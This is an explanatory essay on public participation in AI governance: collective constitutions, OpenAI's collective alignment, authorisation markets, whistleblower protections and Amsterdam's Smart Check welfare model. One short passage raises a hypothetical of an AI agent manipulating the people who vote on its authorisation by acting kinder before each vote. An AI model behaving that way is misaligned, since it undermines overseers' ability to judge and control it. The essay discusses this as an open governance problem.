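| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

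The combined models did better on every row, but this is weak evidence that participation was the reason. Choosing charities at random would have produced an even more equal distribution (a score of 32), and a model built by one conscientious employee might have done as well as all 23 together. Participation more clearly affected what people learned about each other. An employee discovered that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. One volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty, so he or she trusted the organisation less.

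WeBuildAI let participants set an algorithm's objective, which few of the projects in Delgado and colleagues' review did. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern AI systems built from models that different people contribute, though the researchers ran their test systems centrally.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Ranking charities is a narrow task, but a chatbot has to respond to almost anything, so its developer needs general principles. A *model constitution* is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model and judge its behaviour. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers using these principles, and training favours the answers that fit them better. Anthropic wrote the first constitution for its Claude models itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration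 of Human Rights.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to get a constitution for an AI model from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it.

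Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per contributed statement. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

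Polis then looked for people who had voted alike. It reduced each person's pattern of votes to a point on a two-dimensional map and used a clustering algorithm to divide the points into opinion groups, of which it found two. The researchers scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the product, across the groups, of the estimated probability that a member agrees:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s* | group A) × P(agree with *s* | group B)

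A score of 1 means that everyone in both groups agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. If group A contains nine-tenths of the participants and all of them agree, the score is still 0 when nobody in group B agrees.

| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.72 |
| Second statement | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |

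A simple vote would barely distinguish the two statements, but multiplying lets the small group sharply lower the second one's score. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution, so the first would have just missed.

The researchers set that cut-off to make the public's document comparable to Anthropic's own constitution, not because of a view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

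The score is less exact than it looks. The 275 statements averaged at most about 139 votes each. A group with a tenth of the participants would supply about 14 of those votes, so one person changing her mind would move the group's figure by about 7 percentage points.

The result can also depend on how many groups the algorithm finds. Suppose 88% of every group agrees with one statement, while 95% of group A and 85% of group B agree with another. The second statement scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.77. But suppose group B contains two equal-sized subgroups, with 100% agreement in one and 70% in the other. If the algorithm separates them, the second statement's score falls to 0.665 and the first's to 0.681, so the first now ranks higher.

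Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if the clustering identifies it as a group. If 5% of participants were blind and spread evenly across both groups, a statement about how a chatbot should describe pictures could score 0.90 even if every blind participant objected to it.

### What the public's principles changed

The two constitutions share roughly half their ideas. The full lists in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* show how they differ. The public cared more about objectivity, and asked for answers that are clear and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic devoted about a quarter of its 58 principles to threats to humanity and to an AI's own desires, aims or wish for power. The public list has only a few of these, including one against answers that "control, rule, or lead humans". This difference may reflect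 what worried people in 2023, or just that the researchers had asked for rules for a chatbot.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on a public constitution and another on the standard constitution, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. It did about as well as the standard model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). People who compared the models' answers found them about equally helpful. They rated the standard model slightly more harmless, which implies that it would win about 53 in 100 comparisons.

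The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans of different political views. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group than the standard model, probably because it followed the public's request for impartiality and declined more often to give an opinion. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

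The drop in bias is encouraging, but the two constitutions differ in length, wording and subject, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A good editor at Anthropic might have achieved the same drop by adding a principle about disability. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts, but it is unclear whether the public's votes influenced the document.

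### A statement everyone can sign

Polis can choose only among statements that people have written. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in *Science* that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about public discussion. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and choose a draft. If one draft beat every other head to head, the rule picked it. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

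The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The successful statements included dissenters' views as well as the majority's. The researchers got similar results with a sample that matched the British population.

A preference of 56% is modest, and the participants were judging statements, not making decisions. Claimants and taxpayers might sign a statement that fraud software should be accurate and fair, but the benefits office would still not know where to set the threshold. The machine is likely to be more useful for finding existing agreement in a group than for resolving disagreements.

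### OpenAI asks the public

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec, its counterpart to a constitution. In 2023 the company gave ten teams $100,000 each to try democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Transcription software handled several Filipino languages badly, which made it harder to include their speakers.

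In every session, one team found a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. The team looked for rules that opposing groups would both support. More than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported each guideline it produced with American participants, even on vaccines. Another team produced several statements to represent the range of opinion, since a single consensus can hide it.

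After the grants, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). For *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, researchers recruited another group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings. The researchers had picked requests on which people might reasonably differ.

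OpenAI instructed a model to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Spec. One could check this by measuring how often the same model agrees with people when it hasn't read the Spec. The average also doesn't show whether everyone accepts four-fifths of the rules or a fifth of people reject nearly all of them.

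Where people and the model disagreed, researchers and a second AI system proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that would not show up in a single conversation. They adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

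Among other changes, OpenAI clarified its rule on political persuasion. The new wording, as the consultancy OwnYourAI reproduces it, allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of politician or party, provided it doesn't exploit the traits of particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*. OpenAI deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

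The refusal is easy to defend, because a participant who sees one tailored message has no reason to think about a campaign sending ten million of them. But that is a reason to give people more information before they answer, and not necessarily a reason for the company to answer for them. This process was level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, because the public advised and OpenAI interpreted the advice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways of gathering public feedback that the company is investing in.

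### The power to frame the question

In all these projects, organisers' choices before and after the count could matter as much as the voting rule. One such choice is how to ask people for their judgements. An employee of 412 Food Rescue compared pairs of charities, and the model built from her answers favoured short journeys because the comparisons reminded her of daily work. When she wrote her own rules, she favoured poor neighbourhoods. She eventually chose the first model as more realistic, but a researcher using either method alone would have missed one of her views.

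Organisers also choose the options. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues, using the example of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on a form but can't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, families asked to rank three thresholds for fraud software couldn't use their rankings to ask for a clearer application form.

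On Polis, people can add options, but a moderator may remove them. Huang and colleagues removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. They considered it out of scope because a chatbot could not report anything and changing its constitution wouldn't enable it to. Their decision was reasonable for the chatbot they were training, but developers now give AI agents access to email and other tools, so whether a model should report its user to the police has become a practical question. Because they removed the proposal, nobody knows what the 1,002 participants thought about it.

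Then someone has to turn what people said into instructions. The researchers reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which seems to change little. Merging similar statements was a bigger decision, because repeating an idea can give it more influence in training. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, whereas in the public's list an idea that many people had proposed separately could end up as a single principle.

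The procedure's largest gap is the questions it left unsettled. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they never had to choose between them. One of their principles favours answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", and another discourages answers that encourage unlawful acts. The two conflict when a user asks how to pick a lock, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Selecting for consensus also tends to drop contested subjects. The researchers' starting statements included one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and one that it should protect free speech even when the content might be offensive, but neither is in the final list. When those subjects come up, the model's response will depend on its other principles and its earlier training.

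Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so outsiders can check how different choices would have changed the list. Organisers could also show participants the final wording and some of the trained model's answers, and let them send the wording back for revision.

### Two formal proposals from 2026

Bachmann and colleagues point out that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees about how it treats people's preferences. They propose judging any deployed AI system as a *social choice function*, which is a rule that takes people's preferences and returns a choice. In their notation,

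*f*(*X*, *P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P*<sub>n</sub>) = *Y*

where *X* is a user's request, each *P* is what one stakeholder wants from the system, and *Y* is the response. Their example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find university courses. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants it to mention that university. Many current systems ignore such preferences or have no way to receive them.

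This makes it possible to borrow tests from voting theory. One is that nobody should do worse by stating a preference than by staying silent. A chatbot could fail this test if a university said it was eager to be mentioned and the chatbot's owner charged it more for a mention as a result. Another is that the system should never give an answer when everyone prefers a different one it could have given. Complex systems won't pass every time, so Bachmann and colleagues would count how often a system fails over many requests. They would also check whether it keeps disappointing the same people, for instance by leaving out a small university with a suitable course.

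Some tests borrowed from voting don't work well here. One requires a system to treat all stakeholders alike, which rules out giving more weight to those with more at stake but still allows a system that ignores everybody.

They recommend choosing a constitution with methods designed for elections with several winners, some of which give each group seats in proportion to its size. This could keep the contested principles that group-aware consensus drops. But members of a parliament can contradict each other and then vote, whereas a model with contradictory principles has to resolve the conflict by itself in each conversation.

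Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way to decide whether an AI agent may run at all. In each period, people who want the agent to operate put money or tokens into an authorisation market, and people whom it harms put theirs into a halt market. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

*S* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)²

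If five supporters give 4 each, their side scores (5 × √4)², or 100. A single objector who gives 36 gets a score of 36, so the supporters win although they gave only 20 in total. The agent may start if support reaches a minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin. It may continue while the lead stays above a second margin, which can be smaller. An approved agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing, which the chip itself enforces. Outside safety assessors set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

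The formula is meant to stop rich people from buying decisions, but it also works against small groups with a lot to lose. In the earlier example of the town voting on fraud software, 10,000 residents gained 1 unit each and 300 claimants lost 50 each. If everyone contributed as much as they stood to gain or lose, support would score 100 million and opposition 4.5 million. The market would authorise the software by about 22 to 1, although the software would do more harm than good.

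The formula also works only if each contributor is a distinct person. If the objector who gave 36 could pose as four people giving 9 each, her side would score (4 × 3)², or 144, and beat the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system verifies contributors' identities.

They would not use their markets for decisions about irreversible or catastrophic harm, where they want safety limits to take priority, or for general-purpose chatbots, whose stakeholders have no clear boundary. The markets suit an agent that allocates electricity on a local grid well, and one that delivers public services such as benefits moderately well. Bachmann and colleagues' tests could apply to many more systems, but a failed test doesn't stop anything, whereas the markets produce a decision and enforce it. The markets also avoid majority cycles by offering only two options, so the agent's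 designer decides what people are authorising.

Chandra and colleagues consider their hardest unsolved problem to be that the agent can influence the people who vote on it. Ordinary public projects don't have this problem, because a bridge can't influence the vote on its funding. An agent that writes a benefits office's letters could become more generous and courteous shortly before each vote. Judging it on verified outcomes instead of its popularity would help, but no instrument can verify many of the harms, including a family's distress at a false accusation.

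## How people can object, refuse and appeal

A ballot or survey collects answers to a question somebody else chose, and some of the people affected object to the question itself. For example, a mother on benefits may have no view on what threshold the office should set in its fraud software, because she thinks the office should not score families at all.

*Dissent* is an objection that challenges the basis of a decision and aims to change or stop it. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues described it in engineering terms, as deliberate feedback unlike anything a system has received before, "serving to challenge the grounds for consensus on system specification". They borrowed the idea from Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks that through dissent, democracies learn that a law needs changing.

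Dissent is different from a complaint, a refusal to use a system or a "no" in a survey, though each can look like it. A benefits claimant who tells the office that its software misread her payslip is complaining, because she wants the office to apply its own rule properly. If she stops applying, nobody can tell from her absence what was wrong. If she ticks "disagree" on a questionnaire, she has given one of the answers its designers expected. She dissents when she tells the city council that the office should not judge her by what earlier claimants did. She would still object even if the software read every payslip correctly.

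Complaints can turn into dissent. Several hundred complaints about misread payslips may show that the rule itself is bad, if somebody reads them together. Dobbe and colleagues require dissent to be unlike earlier input. This seems too strict, because the second family to raise an objection would no longer count as dissenting. But the requirement helps explain why organisations overlook dissent, since a form with boxes for a wrong income and a wrong address has no place for a new kind of objection.

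### When people cannot leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that people have two main responses to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave it (*exit*) or speak up to change it (*voice*). He started from the puzzle of why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the lorries had made matters worse, because they drew away the customers who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest. The lost revenue mattered little because the government covered the railway's losses.

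Dobbe and colleagues turn exit and voice into questions about AI systems. To check whether exit is real, they ask whether people can withdraw completely, what they risk by doing so, whether another system is available and what happens to their data afterwards. For voice, they ask whether people have a clear way to make proposals and whether anyone regularly considers and tests them.

People have little ability to opt out of police and welfare systems. In their earlier paper, Dobbe and colleagues suggested that Amazon could let vulnerable groups opt out when a public body uses its face-matching service. It is hard to see how this would work for police searches, because the software would have to recognise a person's face in order to leave her out, and wanted people would opt out too.

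In welfare, exit can look like success to a manager, because the benefits office spends less when someone who is entitled to benefits doesn't apply for fear of an investigation. By contrast, a shop that drives customers away loses income, which gives its owner a reason to ask why. Voice therefore matters more in welfare, because it is the only response that shows the office something is wrong.

Exit and voice can also work together. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (September 2026) relayed a report that three US senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. People who knew about the talks said the main motive was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Most resignations have no such effect, but this one was public, and the researcher knew things that the senators didn't.

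### Five tests

A channel for dissent can be judged by five questions:

1. Who may use it?
2. Are they safe from punishment if they do?
3. Can they get the information they need?
4. Must someone answer them?
5. Can it change or stop the system?

Anyone can use a hospital's suggestion box anonymously, but it is a poor way to object to the hospital's warning model if patients know nothing about the model and nobody has to reply. A court order can stop a system outright, but only someone who knows enough to sue and can afford a lawyer can seek one. The features of a good objection process can also conflict. Anonymity, for instance, protects an objector but makes it harder to ask her for details.

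### Staff who raise the alarm

Employees of AI companies usually have information that outsiders lack, so they mainly need protection when they speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help. Those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, they said, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

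Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount this history and argue that the problem persists. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of objecting can tell who is right, and the uncertainty may be enough to keep those colleagues quiet.

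California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law specifically to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists employers' duties, which are to tell staff about their rights every year, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, update the person who reported every month, and send summaries to directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover her legal fees, according to the official digest on CalMatters. This channel does better than most on the fourth test.

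Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of whistleblowers the law protects. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who happens to find a hazard may not qualify.

The danger also has to involve a catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee might believe that a model will help criminals steal $20,000 from each of 10,000 pensioners. The total loss would be $200 million, so her warning would not qualify unless the company had also broken the law.

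Under California's SB 53, the state keeps employees' reports out of its public records, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymous yearly totals. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only the reports that developers send. The state can seek penalties from a developer, but an employee's report does not stop the release of a model.

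From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. Authorities normally have to give feedback within three months, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the punishment was for another reason. But the directive covers breaches of law, so it doesn't fully address the 2024 complaint. The gap is smaller for the most capable general-purpose models, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can report that as a breach.

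The United States had no federal law of this kind in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared three proposals. They preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal and well below California's threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. However, the Senate's draft safety bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the final wording were broad enough to override SB 53, the bill could weaken protection for Californians.

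### Dissent with the boss's signature

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate much of AI research and so develop faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

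*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the statement, and the statement's own page later listed 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

This dissent is unusual because it challenges the industry-wide assumption that each company has to move as fast as its rivals, without challenging any employer's decision. An Anthropic researcher risked little by signing a document that her chief executive had also signed. She would have risked much more by naming a model that Anthropic ought not to release. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had less support and made requests of their own employers.

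The government had no duty to reply to the statement, which could not stop anything by itself. The statement may have made it easier for the heads of three companies to call for slower progress in September. Amodei was one of them, but he had already signed the statement, so his later call is weak evidence that employees changed his mind.

### A right to a human reviewer

People outside the companies have different rights, mostly about decisions that affect them personally. The table shows the main ones in EU law.

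| Right | What a person can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human reviewer, and a chance to give her side and contest the decision | Covers only significant decisions made solely by automated means |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of such a decision | Explains the decision without changing it |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to the authority that supervises the market | The authority takes it into account but need not settle her case |
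| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Covers only certain high-risk systems |

The two GDPR rights have applied since 2018. Because they cover decisions made "solely" by automated means, an organisation could try to avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled for an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. It said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

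The AI Act's two rights were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules. This would not directly postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions, but that right is of little use before anyone has to treat a system as high-risk.

These rights do fairly well on the first four tests, at least for someone who knows that a computer was involved. They do less well on the fifth, because they let her change her own result but not the system. That is enough if the software made a mistake about her, but not if the rule is wrong for everyone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Parents could appeal, but many lost because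 until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that a small error could cost a family its entire allowance.

In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition to it unchanged. They may object to the use of AI in welfare decisions, not just to its mistakes.

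### Bans and minority reports

A city can refuse a system for everyone. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition, and several other cities later did the same. A ban passes the fifth test more clearly than any appeal. It also protects people who never learn that the software has searched for their faces.

Bans also have limits. San Francisco's ban on face recognition could not bind federal agencies or police in the next county, and in 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers there and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Elected councils can also reverse a ban. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for some violent crimes in 2022. People who think the technology is always wrong will see that as a defeat, but it also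 addresses the worry that a refusal is permanent.

A group that loses a vote can still ask for a minority report, a written objection that the organisers publish with the decision. Several members of the Snohomish County assembly got something like this when facilitators put their environmental proposals in an appendix. A minority report doesn't block the decision, but it takes little effort and prevents officials from saying later that nobody warned them.

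### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave its critics a formal channel for objections before it tested a welfare-fraud model, then released enough data for outsiders to check the results. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation of the model in June 2025.

When someone applied for benefits in Amsterdam, a caseworker looked for irregularities and could send the application to investigators. The investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home without warning. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

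The city designed the model carefully, choosing a type whose workings people can follow and leaving out gender, nationality and postcode. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past claims, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee then checked the flagged applications. But the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices as well as their skill.

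Late in 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the members still opposed the plan. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. They also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

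Their argument about proportion is somewhat persuasive. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent and 70 would be flagged, so even screening that caught every fraud would send about 40 people who had not cheated to an investigator. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest errors, which could leave a family in debt if nobody caught them early.

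The team removed age and some other variables and continued with the model. It treated the council's letter as advice on which variables to use, although the members' main point was that the model should not exist. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to agree. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said everyone on the council had been against the model.

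### What the tests found

Amsterdam ran its first model on recent welfare applications in 2022. Investigators checked the results, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
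| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against foreigners. The last row shows a bias against Dutch applicants, since flags on their applications were more likely to be mistakes. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can remove all these gaps at once. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, but it was also a value judgment. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in". She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

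The team also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The team then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate. Lighthouse Reports found that this made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not examined.

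In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The earlier bias was reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

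The sources conflict on performance. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their method, although they relied on the city to run the calculations. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the results on bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 15% of the time.

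### Did dissent or the results stop it?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project, saying the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The pilot results were the immediate cause of the decision to stop Smart Check, because they came just before it and gave the alderman his reason. The city had continued with the project for 20 months after the Participation Council's letter, so the council didn't stop it by itself.

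But Groot Wassink could have continued despite the results. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and the extra investigations may have come from too low a threshold, which would have been easy to fix. Groot Wassink said that if he had continued with a biased algorithm, "there would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me". Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its algorithms, had publicly urged it to stop. Without the critics and the memory of the childcare scandal, the same results might well have led to another year of testing. Dissent probably affected how much proof of fairness the alderman wanted, and the model then failed to meet that standard. In its account, the city calls participation "crucial", but that gives the city too much credit, because it had rejected the council's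 main advice.

By the five tests, the council did well on information and got a partial answer, but it had no power to stop anything. In January 2024, the municipality abolished it, saying an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing suggests that this was revenge, but it left benefit recipients without a formal council for a year.

The council that replaced it has clearer rights but about the same power. Under the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints six to twelve members, must give them adequate information and must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. The executive may still reject the advice, and the bylaw doesn't require it to explain why. A general rule on rotating members bars former members of the old council from joining, which also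 excludes the people who knew most about Smart Check.

### Giving objectors a veto

Affected people might want a veto because advice is so easy to overrule. The usual objection is that a small group could then block a system that helps many others. Stopping a system also means relying on another process, which can be biased too. When Amsterdam stopped its system, it went back to caseworkers whose bias its own tests had exposed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the decision was "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

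Giving the Participation Council a veto in March 2022 would have saved much of the money and spared 1,600 applicants an experiment. It would probably also have prevented the comparison that showed caseworkers were treating women unfairly, which claimants would want to know. A veto over using the model on real applicants, but not over research, would have avoided that loss, because the team could have tested the model on old applications and then presented the results when asking for permission.

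Time limits would reduce the harm from a mistaken veto. Britain's House of Lords can usually delay a bill for about a year but not defeat it, which gives opponents time to persuade the public. A council of claimants could have a similar power to suspend a system for six months. Objectors also need deadlines. Amsterdam's new council has six weeks to give advice and may extend this once, by up to four weeks. That is fair for a short proposal, but not for a technical file that took the city three years to produce. Even a temporary suspension works badly for frontier models, since six months could be most of a model's useful life, and for urgent safety updates.

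Another safeguard is to require objectors to give reasons. They could name the harm they fear and the evidence that would change their minds, and an independent panel could set aside a veto that rested on a clear mistake. The Participation Council's letter would have met this standard easily. Officials should have to give reasons too, or they could answer a detailed objection with a single line. Requiring reasons favours people who write well, so a council would need paid help with drafting, which Amsterdam's new rules provide.

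The number of objections needed to block a system could also depend on the harm it might do. Suppose a panel of 20 claimants considers two systems. One is harmless, but each member has a 10% chance of objecting to it. The other is harmful, and each member has a 40% chance of noticing and objecting. If the members judge independently, the chances of a block are as follows.

| Objections needed | Support needed to go ahead | Harmless system blocked | Harmful system blocked |
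|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 88% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 18 of 20 | 32% | Over 99% |
| 7 | 14 of 20 | 0.2% | 75% |
| 15 | 6 of 20 | Almost never | 0.2% |

The critics of vetoes are right about the first row, where a single objector can stop nearly anything. But if 15 members have to object, the panel gives almost no protection. For software that can cut off a family's income, requiring three objections might be justified even though it would block a third of the harmless systems, especially if the office can revise and resubmit a proposal. Requiring seven would suit a program that only chooses whom to investigate. Someone other than the office should decide which category its software belongs to.
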